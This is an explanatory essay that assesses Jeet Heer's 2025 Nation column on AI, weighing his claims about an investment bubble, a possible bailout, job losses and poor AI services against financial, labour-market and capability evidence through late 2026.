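# Jeet Heer on the AI boom and the tech industry's promises

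## Who Jeet Heer is and what he has said about AI

Jeet Heer is a Canadian journalist and critic who writes about politics and culture for *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine. His early books are mostly about comics. He and Kent Worcester edited *A Comics Studies Reader* (2008), which won the Rollins Book Award, and in 2013 he published a study of Françoise Mouly, the art editor of *The New Yorker*, and her work with the cartoonist Art Spiegelman. He published a collection of essays and reviews, *Sweet Lechery*, in 2014. He was a staff writer at *The New Republic* before becoming national affairs correspondent at *The Nation* in 2019. He left to write on the newsletter platform Substack and returned to the same post in May 2022. Since then he has hosted the magazine's weekly podcast, *The Time of Monsters*, and he also writes a monthly column, "Morbid Symptoms". Both titles derive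 from a passage by the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci about a period when an old order is dying and a new one has yet to arrive.

Little of this output is about AI. Heer's fullest statement on it is his column *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, published in *The Nation* on 12 December 2025. In it he treats AI as a question of money and power, and asks who profits from the boom, who pays for it and which politicians have sided with the industry.

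Most of what the press has called AI since 2022 is generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of such material. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, is a generative AI system trained to predict text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next slightly more likely. After a great many repetitions, the model can write by choosing a word or fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again. The essay *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* calls such systems "prediction machines" and likens them to a word processor that offers to complete a half-typed word. That comparison fits the first stage of training but leaves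 out the later stages, in which developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on math or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

AI hype means claims about what AI can do or will earn that go beyond the evidence. A technology can do most of what its sellers promise and still lose money for the people who financed it, and a critic can be right about the finances while knowing little about the software.

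The word "AI" is also imprecise. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, objects to the term in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) because people use it as though it named a coherent set of technologies, which in her view it does not. Heer does not cite her, but her complaint applies to his column. He uses "AI" at different points to mean an investment boom, a cause of job loss, a provider of bad services and a copier of art, and evidence for one of these does little to support the others.

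### The record since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months. Rival products from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic soon followed. Over the next two years, Heer devoted episodes of his podcast for The Nation, *The Time of Monsters with Jeet Heer*, to the car workers' strike, abortion politics, the war in Gaza, the case for abolishing Harvard and the *Star Wars* series *Andor*. An online catalogue of the podcast describes several dozen episodes from 2022 to 2024, and none of the descriptions mentions ChatGPT, OpenAI or AI art.

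Heer's known published writing on AI consists of two columns from 2025. The first, from 30 June, is about the investor Peter Thiel and mentions AI in a list, and the second is the December column. He added little in 2026. The archive of The Nation's *The Time of Monsters* has ten episodes from between 30 March and 23 June, on subjects such as the Iran war, Alberta separatism and the journalist Bari Weiss. The closest to the AI industry is an 11 May conversation with Branko Marcetic about Thiel, Steve Bannon and Jeffrey Epstein. Heer's columns that autumn were about the midterm elections and their aftermath, and none has AI in its title.

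This count could be low, because titles and episode notes leave out passing remarks, and Heer also posts on X. Still, readers will find no column by him devoted to ChatGPT, to OpenAI as a company, or to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's firm xAI.

Neither of the two columns discusses how the models work. Heer does not describe training, report a test of a model's abilities or say which tasks a model can and cannot do. He comes closest when he briefly mentions the low quality of AI services while explaining why the public dislikes the industry. His case is mostly about ownership, work and political influence, so even large advances in what the models can do would not affect most of it. The columns also give no reason to think the technology is weak.

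Other contributors to *The Nation* have gone further into the subject, and their arguments could easily be mistaken for Heer's. The magazine carries Paris Marx's podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. In the 30 November 2026 episode, *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*, Marx (2026) and Eryk Salvaggio discussed how large technology companies' stories of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, distract from the harms of generative AI. Heer takes no position on that question in either column.

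### The Silicon Valley right

Heer's coverage of the AI industry began with its owners. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, he released an episode called "Elon Musk and the Silicon Valley Right". Musk had just bought Twitter. Heer's guest, the journalist Jacob Silverman, had profiled a circle of investors for *The New Republic* that included Musk, Thiel and David Sacks. The profile called them "the Paypal mafia", after the payments company where several of them made their first fortunes.

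The Nation's episode notes roughly separate Heer's views from those of his guest, Silverman. Heer judged that Musk had spread a conspiracy theory, that his agenda was murky and that his reasons for wanting an influential platform mattered more than whether he could make it profitable. The account of the group and its label come from Silverman's reporting. The two men then discussed how the group's members were reshaping American politics on hate speech and criminal justice. There is no mention of AI in the notes. The connection to AI came later, when Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Sacks became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025.

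By the spring of 2025, Heer had moved from describing a clique to describing a whole class of people. In The Nation's *The Secret Clubhouse for Reactionary Plutocrats* (2025), an episode from 4 May, he and his colleague Chris Lehmann, who had written a column on the subject, discussed private group chats in which wealthy technology figures complained about "wokeness" and praised Trump's policies. Heer writes in his introduction that Silicon Valley has moved to the right in the last few years, with Musk as the public face of a larger trend. He promises that Lehmann will explain why these men "are becoming open supporters of autocracy", which assumes that they are. The notes to this episode do not mention AI either.

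Heer first brings up AI eight weeks later, in his column on Thiel, *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), which responds to a long interview Thiel gave Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Thiel holds that the West has stagnated since the 1970s, with slow growth and few great discoveries, and he blames the counterculture of the 1960s. Heer accepts that the stagnation may be real but prefers the explanation of left-wing historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner, who describe a long downturn in the major capitalist economies. He ridicules Thiel's version, pointing out that Richard Nixon, not the hippies, won in 1968. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher later deregulated and cut taxes for the rich, he argues, but the stagnation continued.

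Heer writes that politics has failed Thiel and other plutocrats, so they are toying with "secession from society and the human species". He lists four means: freezing the dead for later revival, building libertarian settlements at sea, colonizing Mars and AI. He says almost nothing else about AI in this column. Douthat is sharper on the subject, asking Thiel whether people are "raising money by pretending that we're going to build a machine god" and whether it is all hype. When Douthat also asks whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitates at length before answering yes.

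Heer relies heavily on that hesitation when he writes that it is hard to avoid concluding that Thiel "and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species". The interview is decent evidence about Thiel. Heer's evidence about the other billionaires is Mark Zuckerberg's retreat from philanthropy for the poor and Jeff Bezos's wedding in Venice, and neither has much to do with leaving the species behind.

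Summarizing the left-wing historians in the column, Heer writes that American elites answered the downturn by empowering finance, "leading to a series of bubbles". He does not apply this to AI. But when he called the AI boom a likely bubble in December, he already had a theory that stagnant, finance-led economies produce bubbles, which may explain why he reached that verdict without looking at the products.

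### The "architects of AI"

On 11 December 2025, *Time* named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Heer opened his column the next day with one of the issue's covers, a painting by the illustrator Jason Seiler based on *Lunch atop a Skyscraper*, the 1932 photograph of ironworkers eating on a steel beam about 850 feet up during the construction of Rockefeller Center. Seiler replaced the ironworkers with eight leaders of the AI business: Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Fei-Fei Li of World Labs.

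Heer, who has written a book about the art editor of *The New Yorker*, looks closely at the *Time* cover and sees in it the industry's whole effect on labor. He writes that *Time* "has elevated the ultrarich at the expense of the working class", whose members are "displaced and erased", though he allows that the magazine may not have intended this. He is plainly right about the painting, in which executives sit where the ironworkers sat. But a picture can't show that AI puts people out of work, so his claim about the economy is so far only an assertion. He discusses jobs only briefly, later in the column.

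The contrast is also less clear than he makes it. The men in the old photograph were real ironworkers, but they were posing to publicize Rockefeller Center, a rich family's building. And Heer's description of the eight as "Silicon Valley billionaires who are investing in AI" blurs some differences. Hassabis runs a laboratory based in London, and he and Li both came to business from research. Su and Huang mainly sell the chips that the others' companies buy, so they earn revenue from a spending boom however much the buyers eventually make from it.

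Heer also charges that the cover "thwarts creativity by mindlessly aping an earlier work of art", a trait he says it shares with AI. This is the column's only comment on how generative AI uses its material, and the comparison is weak. One may find Seiler's painting lazy, but he borrows openly, and the joke works only if the viewer recognizes the photograph. Illustrators routinely borrow famous images this way, and comics artists have long redrawn well-known covers, as Heer, who co-edited *A Comics Studies Reader*, surely knows.

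Artists have a different complaint against generative AI. Developers train image models on very large numbers of pictures, often without asking the people who made them, and the trained models can produce new pictures with similar features. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, users can ask for work "in the style of" a particular person, which dilutes the market value of that person's own work. The lack of consent and the cheap substitutes would harm artists even if every output were inventive. Heer mentions neither. Including them would have developed his point better and tied his remark about art to his concern with work, since illustrators are workers too.

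Heer also writes that American elites widely share *Time*'s enthusiasm for AI, and he notes in a parenthesis that they include the magazine's owner, the technology billionaire Marc Benioff. Benioff runs Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks for its customers, so he has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI. Heer could have made more of this interest, which readers should know about, but he gives no evidence that Benioff had a hand in choosing the cover. *Time* has also long maintained that it picks its Person of the Year for influence, good or bad, and its past choices include Hitler and Stalin. An editor with no stake in AI and no liking for it could have made the same selection in December 2025. Heer quotes nothing from the articles inside the issue, which would have been a better place than the cover to look for enthusiasm.

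Heer uses the cover mainly to introduce an argument about the Democratic Party. He holds that AI is unpopular because people expect it to take their jobs and raise their bills, and that the AI boom is probably a bubble whose collapse could bring demands for a bailout. Because Trump and the Republicans have tied themselves to the industry, he sees an opening for Democrats to win back working-class voters. The party's economic populists, his name for Democrats who want to restrain large companies, are ready to take it, but its pro-corporate leaders prefer to serve Silicon Valley. He concludes that the party will not win on AI until it replaces those leaders.

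## The investment boom and the fear of a bailout

In the December column, Heer writes that elite enthusiasm for AI has "fueled a frenzy that is rapidly distorting the wider economy". He adds that "there are good reasons to think AI is a bubble", meaning that prices and investment have risen well above what later earnings can support. He also says industry leaders are "already making arguments for a bailout", which would enrage voters. A bailout is public money, or a public guarantee, that keeps private firms or their lenders from failing. Heer makes both claims while explaining why opposition to AI wins votes, and he doesn't give the reasons for thinking AI is a bubble, though other writers have done so at length.

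Heer offers one piece of evidence for the frenzy, a line from *The New York Times* that everything tied to AI was booming in 2025 and almost nothing else was. Growth figures support this. In *Artificial Intelligence: Friend, Foe, Fraud*, the economist L. Randall Wray (2026) attributes 40 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 to AI. He reports that the economy outside the technology sector grew by only 0.1 percent. But investment counts toward growth as soon as a company spends the money, whether or not it ever earns the money back, so these figures don't show whether the boom is sound or a bubble.

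"Distorting" is a stronger word because it implies that AI is taking something from other industries. There is a little evidence for that. *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) cites a December 2025 report on American manufacturing in which purchasing managers warned that large data center projects were absorbing resources that other sectors needed. (A data center is a building full of computers, used here to train and run AI models.) The warning doesn't include a figure for the damage.

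### How the spending could outrun the earnings

The case for a bubble starts with the gap between what the companies spend on AI and what customers pay them for it. In the month of Heer's column, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) put each big technology company's spending on AI chips at $72 billion to $125 billion a year. Their plans have grown since. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend $770 billion on data centers and related equipment that year. Their AI revenue in 2025 was an estimated $25 billion.

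That comparison is a bit unfair, since it sets one year's sales against the next year's construction, and the equipment should earn money for several years. Still, AI sales would have to grow many times over to pay for the construction.

The gap is widest at OpenAI, which had about $20 billion in annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at the end of 2025 and had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. In a letter to Sam Altman, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) compared those commitments with the company's forecasts of $100 billion in sales in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. If sales then stayed at $200 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $1.1 trillion from 2028 through 2033, $300 billion less than it had committed to spend. Her calculation omits the roughly $90 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026 and 2027, but it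 also omits wages and every other cost outside the commitments, so the true gap on those forecasts is probably larger.

AI chips also lose value quickly. When a company buys a machine, it subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the machine. Accountants call this depreciation. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a group of companies invests $670 billion in one year and writes it off evenly over five years. The charge is $670 billion ÷ 5 = $134 billion a year, not including power or staff. If the equipment lasts only three years, the charge rises to about $223 billion a year. If the companies invest the same sum every year and write off each investment over five years, the total annual charge reaches $670 billion in the fifth year.

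So a lot depends on how long a chip stays useful, and the companies make that estimate themselves. The Open Markets Institute says that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle now assume their chips last five or six years but replace them every two or three. It cites the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 housing crash and estimates that such assumptions will hide $176 billion of expenses over three years. The companies could answer that an old chip can still do less demanding work after they buy a new one, which would put its useful life somewhere between the replacement cycle and their own estimate.

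If the sales never arrive, who loses depends on where the money came from. Until the fall of 2025, the technology giants paid for most of the boom with profits from their older businesses, and a company that wastes its own profits mainly hurts its shareholders. Then they began to borrow heavily. Companies took on $125 billion of new debt for AI infrastructure in the first ten months of 2025, more than seven times as much as in the same months of 2024. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which lend on behalf of insurers, pension funds and the very rich and disclose little. For one data center, Meta helped raise $30 billion through a separate company, which keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Lenders must be paid on schedule even if a data center is half empty, so weak sales that would once have lowered a company's share price could now cause defaults.

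Some suppliers also finance their own customers. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, and Nvidia promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of chip financing. Lending to buyers is a legitimate practice and common among carmakers, but Nvidia would be recording sales it had partly paid for, which makes outside demand look stronger than it is. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would lose both a large customer and a large investment.

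The earnings may still come. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* cites estimates that the big cloud companies need more than $2 trillion in revenue by 2030 to justify their plans. The essay concludes that they will fall short because language models can't get much better at reasoning, but the models have since improved more than it predicted. The $2 trillion target still looks very high, but the odds of reaching it depend on what the models can do. Technical progress could therefore weaken Heer's bubble claim more than the rest of his criticism.

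### The "backstop"

The talk of a bailout goes back to November 2025. On 5 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a business conference that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" behind loans for data center chips. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

A lender charges more interest when it fears that a borrower won't repay. If the government promises to cover the loss, the lender can charge less, and taxpayers carry the risk. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), Friar said that guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", which was hard to attract because nobody knew how long the data centers would stay useful.

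She retreated that same evening, writing in a post that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", as The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reported. He did say that the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, according to Bajwa of Reuters. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

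A letter OpenAI sent to the White House on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, makes the retreat less convincing. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) revealed. The company also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment for the grid. Warren points out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal.

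Others had called this a bailout before Heer did. Cooper (2025) had used the word in *The American Prospect* by 7 November, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, whose appeal Yves (2025) republished in *Call Your Congresscritters*, was warning of a taxpayer rescue. Their view has some historical support, because loan guarantees are a classic form of American bailout. Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and $1.5 billion to Chrysler in 1979.

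But those two companies were close to collapse when they asked, whereas OpenAI was losing money to grow, and investors were still willing to give it more. "Subsidy" is a more exact word for what Friar wanted, but a guarantee does commit the public to a bailout if the borrower fails, so Heer's phrase is defensible as shorthand. He is less fair in omitting that Friar and Altman had disowned the idea five weeks before he wrote.

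Heer had better evidence available. Within weeks of ruling out a bailout, Sacks, an official who is also a technology investor, posted that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." This comes close to saying that the industry is too important to fail.

Some critics now use "bailout" much more broadly. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They count two measures as covert bailouts. One is a bill the Senate passed in November 2026 to make data centers and power lines easier to build, and the other is the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data center debt from its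 rules. The exemption matters more because it makes risky loans easier to package and resell, and the more widely those loans spread, the harder it will be for a government to let the borrowers fail.

Even so, Block's covert bailouts prop up businesses in distress, so the term is a stretch for an industry whose main supplier is making record profits. The Trump administration came closer to a real bailout in 2025, when it took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel to shore up its finances. But Intel was in trouble because it had fallen behind its rivals, not because an AI bubble had burst. As markets fell in November 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject in advance any use of public funds, which suggests that even the campaigners thought an overt bailout had not yet happened.

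### The market a year later

The spending has not slowed. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put net income at $65.3 billion and said Nvidia expected about $130 billion in sales the next quarter. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reported that the company also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year to about 75 percent.

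Investors sold anyway, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell 12.25 percent the same day, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) notes that they had not fallen that much in two consecutive months since 2008. By 24 November the PHLX index was 40 percent below its June peak and Anthropic's shares had dropped below their offer price, according to *AI交易疑虑再起全球芯片股大跌* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The index climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.4 percent the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

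It's too early to say the fall vindicates Heer. Doubts about the return on AI spending did drive much of the selling, but 凤凰网 also describes fears about new tariffs and a coming rise in interest rates. Prices had also risen a long way first. The chip index stood at around 7,000 when Heer called AI a likely bubble in his column, and it was still far higher than that after the December fall.

Nvidia's results don't refute him either. Its revenue is money its customers have spent, and one would expect a year of record chip sales in both a sound boom and a bubble. The better test is whether the companies that buy the chips can earn enough from their own customers to cover that spending.

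The industry's best reply on that point is that it can't keep up with demand. Altman argued in November 2025 that a shortage of computing power was already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products and delay features, and that building too little was a bigger risk than building too much. Data centers take years to build, so a company that waits for sales before building will be late. The largest buyers also have profitable businesses that could absorb a big mistake, which few of the failed internet companies of 2000 had. Nvidia's order book a year later shows that these buyers are still backing the argument with their own money.

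This is a serious reply, but it leaves out the price. A company that sells something for less than it costs will usually have more customers than it can serve. American Affairs calculates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $2.25 for every dollar it took in. The shortage is good evidence that people want what the models do, but neither side has shown much evidence of how much of that demand would remain at prices that covered the chips.

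### Overpriced and useless are different things

In a bubble, investors pay too much for an asset, though it may still be useful. Suppose a railway will earn its owners £5 million over its life. They make money if it costs £3 million to build and lose money if it costs £10 million, but the trains carry the same passengers either way. Something like this happened in Britain in the 1840s, when investors paid for more lines than the traffic could make profitable. Many lost heavily, but much of the track stayed in use for generations.

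The dot-com crash of 2000 had a similar aftermath. Companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt, but Wray explains that demand gradually grew until people were using most of the cable. He thinks the AI bubble will leave "waste and destruction" rather than anything as useful. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, had already divided technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that don't.

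Wray has a point about the chips. Cable can carry traffic for decades, while most AI chips bought in 2026 will be worn out or outdated by the early 2030s. But the buildings and their power connections will last longer, and a trained model is a file that someone could buy from a bankrupt developer and keep running. An AI crash would probably leave a good deal behind, though less than the railways did.

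The American railroads also show that a government can refuse a bailout and still keep what is useful. When the Penn Central railroad ran out of money in 1970, Congress turned down its request for help and it went bankrupt. Lawmakers then kept the parts worth saving, and Amtrak, a publicly funded company, began running passenger trains the next year. Heer can oppose a bailout on the same grounds without showing that AI is worthless, which he has never claimed.

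## Lost jobs, poor services and what the models can do

In one sentence of the column, Heer writes that the public dislikes AI because it "drives job loss" and its services are poor, adding in parentheses that the poor services are helping to popularize the word "enshittification". He gives no employment figures and names no bad service, so the evidence for both claims has to come from elsewhere.

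Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, coined "enshittification" in 2022 to describe how online platforms decay. In his account, a platform's owners first treat its users well, often at a loss, until the users depend on it. Then they make the service worse for users to please advertisers and sellers. Once those businesses depend on the platform too, the owners worsen the terms for them as well and keep the gains. Facebook is one of his examples. It first showed people their friends' posts, then filled the page with advertising and publishers' articles, and later made publishers pay to reach their own followers.

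The word therefore means more than poor quality, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that has given bad answers since its launch. AI also did little to make the word popular, since the American Dialect Society had already named it the word of the year for 2023.

Doctorow's term fits AI better as a forecast about prices. *AI Happens* (2026) applies it to the industry's habit of selling cheaply to win users while investors cover the losses, which at OpenAI came to about $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and in Doctorow's account advertisers are often the next group to benefit. But Heer is complaining about services that are already bad. His use of the word makes most sense for companies, such as banks or insurers, that use chatbots to deal with customers who can't easily leave.

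### Cheaper and worse

AI can do poor work and still take people's jobs, because an employer can replace a worker with something worse if it is cheap enough.

Suppose a call center pays its agents $4 a call and they solve the problems of 90 callers in every 100, while a chatbot costs 50 cents a call and solves 60. Over 100 calls, the chatbot saves the company $350 but leaves 30 more customers without help. The company therefore comes out ahead if each extra failure costs it less than about $11.70 ($350 ÷ 30). A failure probably costs more than that when the customer can switch to a competitor, but it may cost the company almost nothing when the customer is stuck in a two-year contract and has to bear the loss.

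The Swedish payments company Klarna seems to have gone through something like this. It announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered and that it was hiring people again.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call inventions of this kind "so-so technologies", which are just good enough for firms to adopt in place of workers. A very productive machine also displaces workers, but it lowers prices and leaves people with more money to spend, which creates work elsewhere. A so-so machine brings few of these benefits. If they are right, the low quality of AI services would make the job losses more harmful. Some survey evidence from France is consistent with this. Genre and Parpais (2026) found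 that 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI early in 2026, but only 31 percent of those using it said they had already seen productivity gains.

Doctorow has long made a similar argument, that AI can't do your job but a salesman can persuade your boss that it can. The title of his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* uses his term for a person who has to serve a machine, for instance by checking its output all day at the machine's pace. He discussed the book in The Nation's *A Practical Guide to Messing With Big Tech Oligarchs* (2026), an episode of a podcast that Heer doesn't host. In the episode notes, AI is "the biggest financial scam in history", a much stronger claim than any in Heer's column.

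### Who is losing work

To test the jobs claim, researchers first need to decide which jobs AI could affect. They usually score each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up, and call this score the occupation's exposure. A high score doesn't mean any employer has bought the software.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known American figures. It uses anonymous payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent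 lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

About half of that 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The rest comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more of them are leaving or losing jobs, so the figure is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

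Iscenko and Millet (2026), reviewing an earlier version of the study, called the claim that AI caused the gap "flawed". One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in 2022, which made many companies cut back on hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains after they adjust for interest rates and leave out technology firms. They add that it grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026, long after rates had peaked. They also found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising. This difference is probably the best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates shouldn't affect occupations differently depending on how people use AI in them.

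Still, they don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. However, a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers using other data have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

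France shows much the same pattern. The Banque de France and the business school HEC examined more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap narrows with age. But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also report in *Generative AI* that contract terminations have fallen, and that firms using AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. So far, these figures show little risk to French employees who already have permanent contracts.

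The Canadian results are less favorable to Heer. Statistics Canada compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the most recent six, using labor force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29. The rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason young Canadians can't find work, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs where AI could more easily replace them.

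Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did drop, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations than in others, though the rates at which workers leave or lose jobs have stayed about equal. The bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may have come before ChatGPT.

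It isn't clear why Canada differs. The Canadian age group mixes teenagers who work in shops with recent graduates, which could hide a problem among the graduates, but the French group is also fairly wide. Mehdi points to American tariffs and swings in immigration, which make any effect of AI hard to pick out.

The claim that AI "drives job loss" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A more defensible claim is that AI is probably making it harder for young people to enter some office occupations in some countries. That is a real harm, but layoff figures don't count people who were never hired. Layoff announcements can also overstate AI's effect. Even Sam Altman has said that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

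The evidence also fits badly with Heer's starting point, his reading of *Time*'s cover as showing AI displacing the working class. A language model can't do much of an ironworker's job. The young people falling behind in the American study include customer service agents, whom many would call working class, but they also include software developers.

### Wrong polling places and right proofs

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) supports Heer's complaint about quality. It reports on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Such errors matter more than bad restaurant tips because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. The error rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot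 and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its interface for developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

That same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

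AI had also become good at large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

The same technology can prove a famous conjecture and get an election deadline wrong, partly because proofs and programs are easier to check. A computer can check a proof line by line, and an engineer can check a rewritten program by running it beside the old one. A model can therefore fail a thousand times in private, and its developers need to keep only the attempt that passes. An answer about voting has no such automatic check. It depends on the voter's county and the date, and the person asking usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The products also differ, because a company can use far more computing power on one theorem than on one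 person's question about early voting.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Software involves both kinds. Rewriting an existing program is mostly verifiable, but deciding whether new code is clear and worth keeping takes judgment. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition, grades code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest result in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison.

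Heer has a fair point about many of the services ordinary people use, especially when a company gives them no other way to get help. But his criticism of what AI provides in general was already too broad in 2025, when programmers relied on AI tools every day, and it is much harder to defend after the results of 2026.

### Two critics of the models themselves

Heer has no theory of why AI services would be bad, but Emily Bender, who objects to the term "AI", does. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to form. Bender and Koller argue that form alone holds too little information for any learner to work out that relation,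 so a model can become fluent without learning what anything means.

They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

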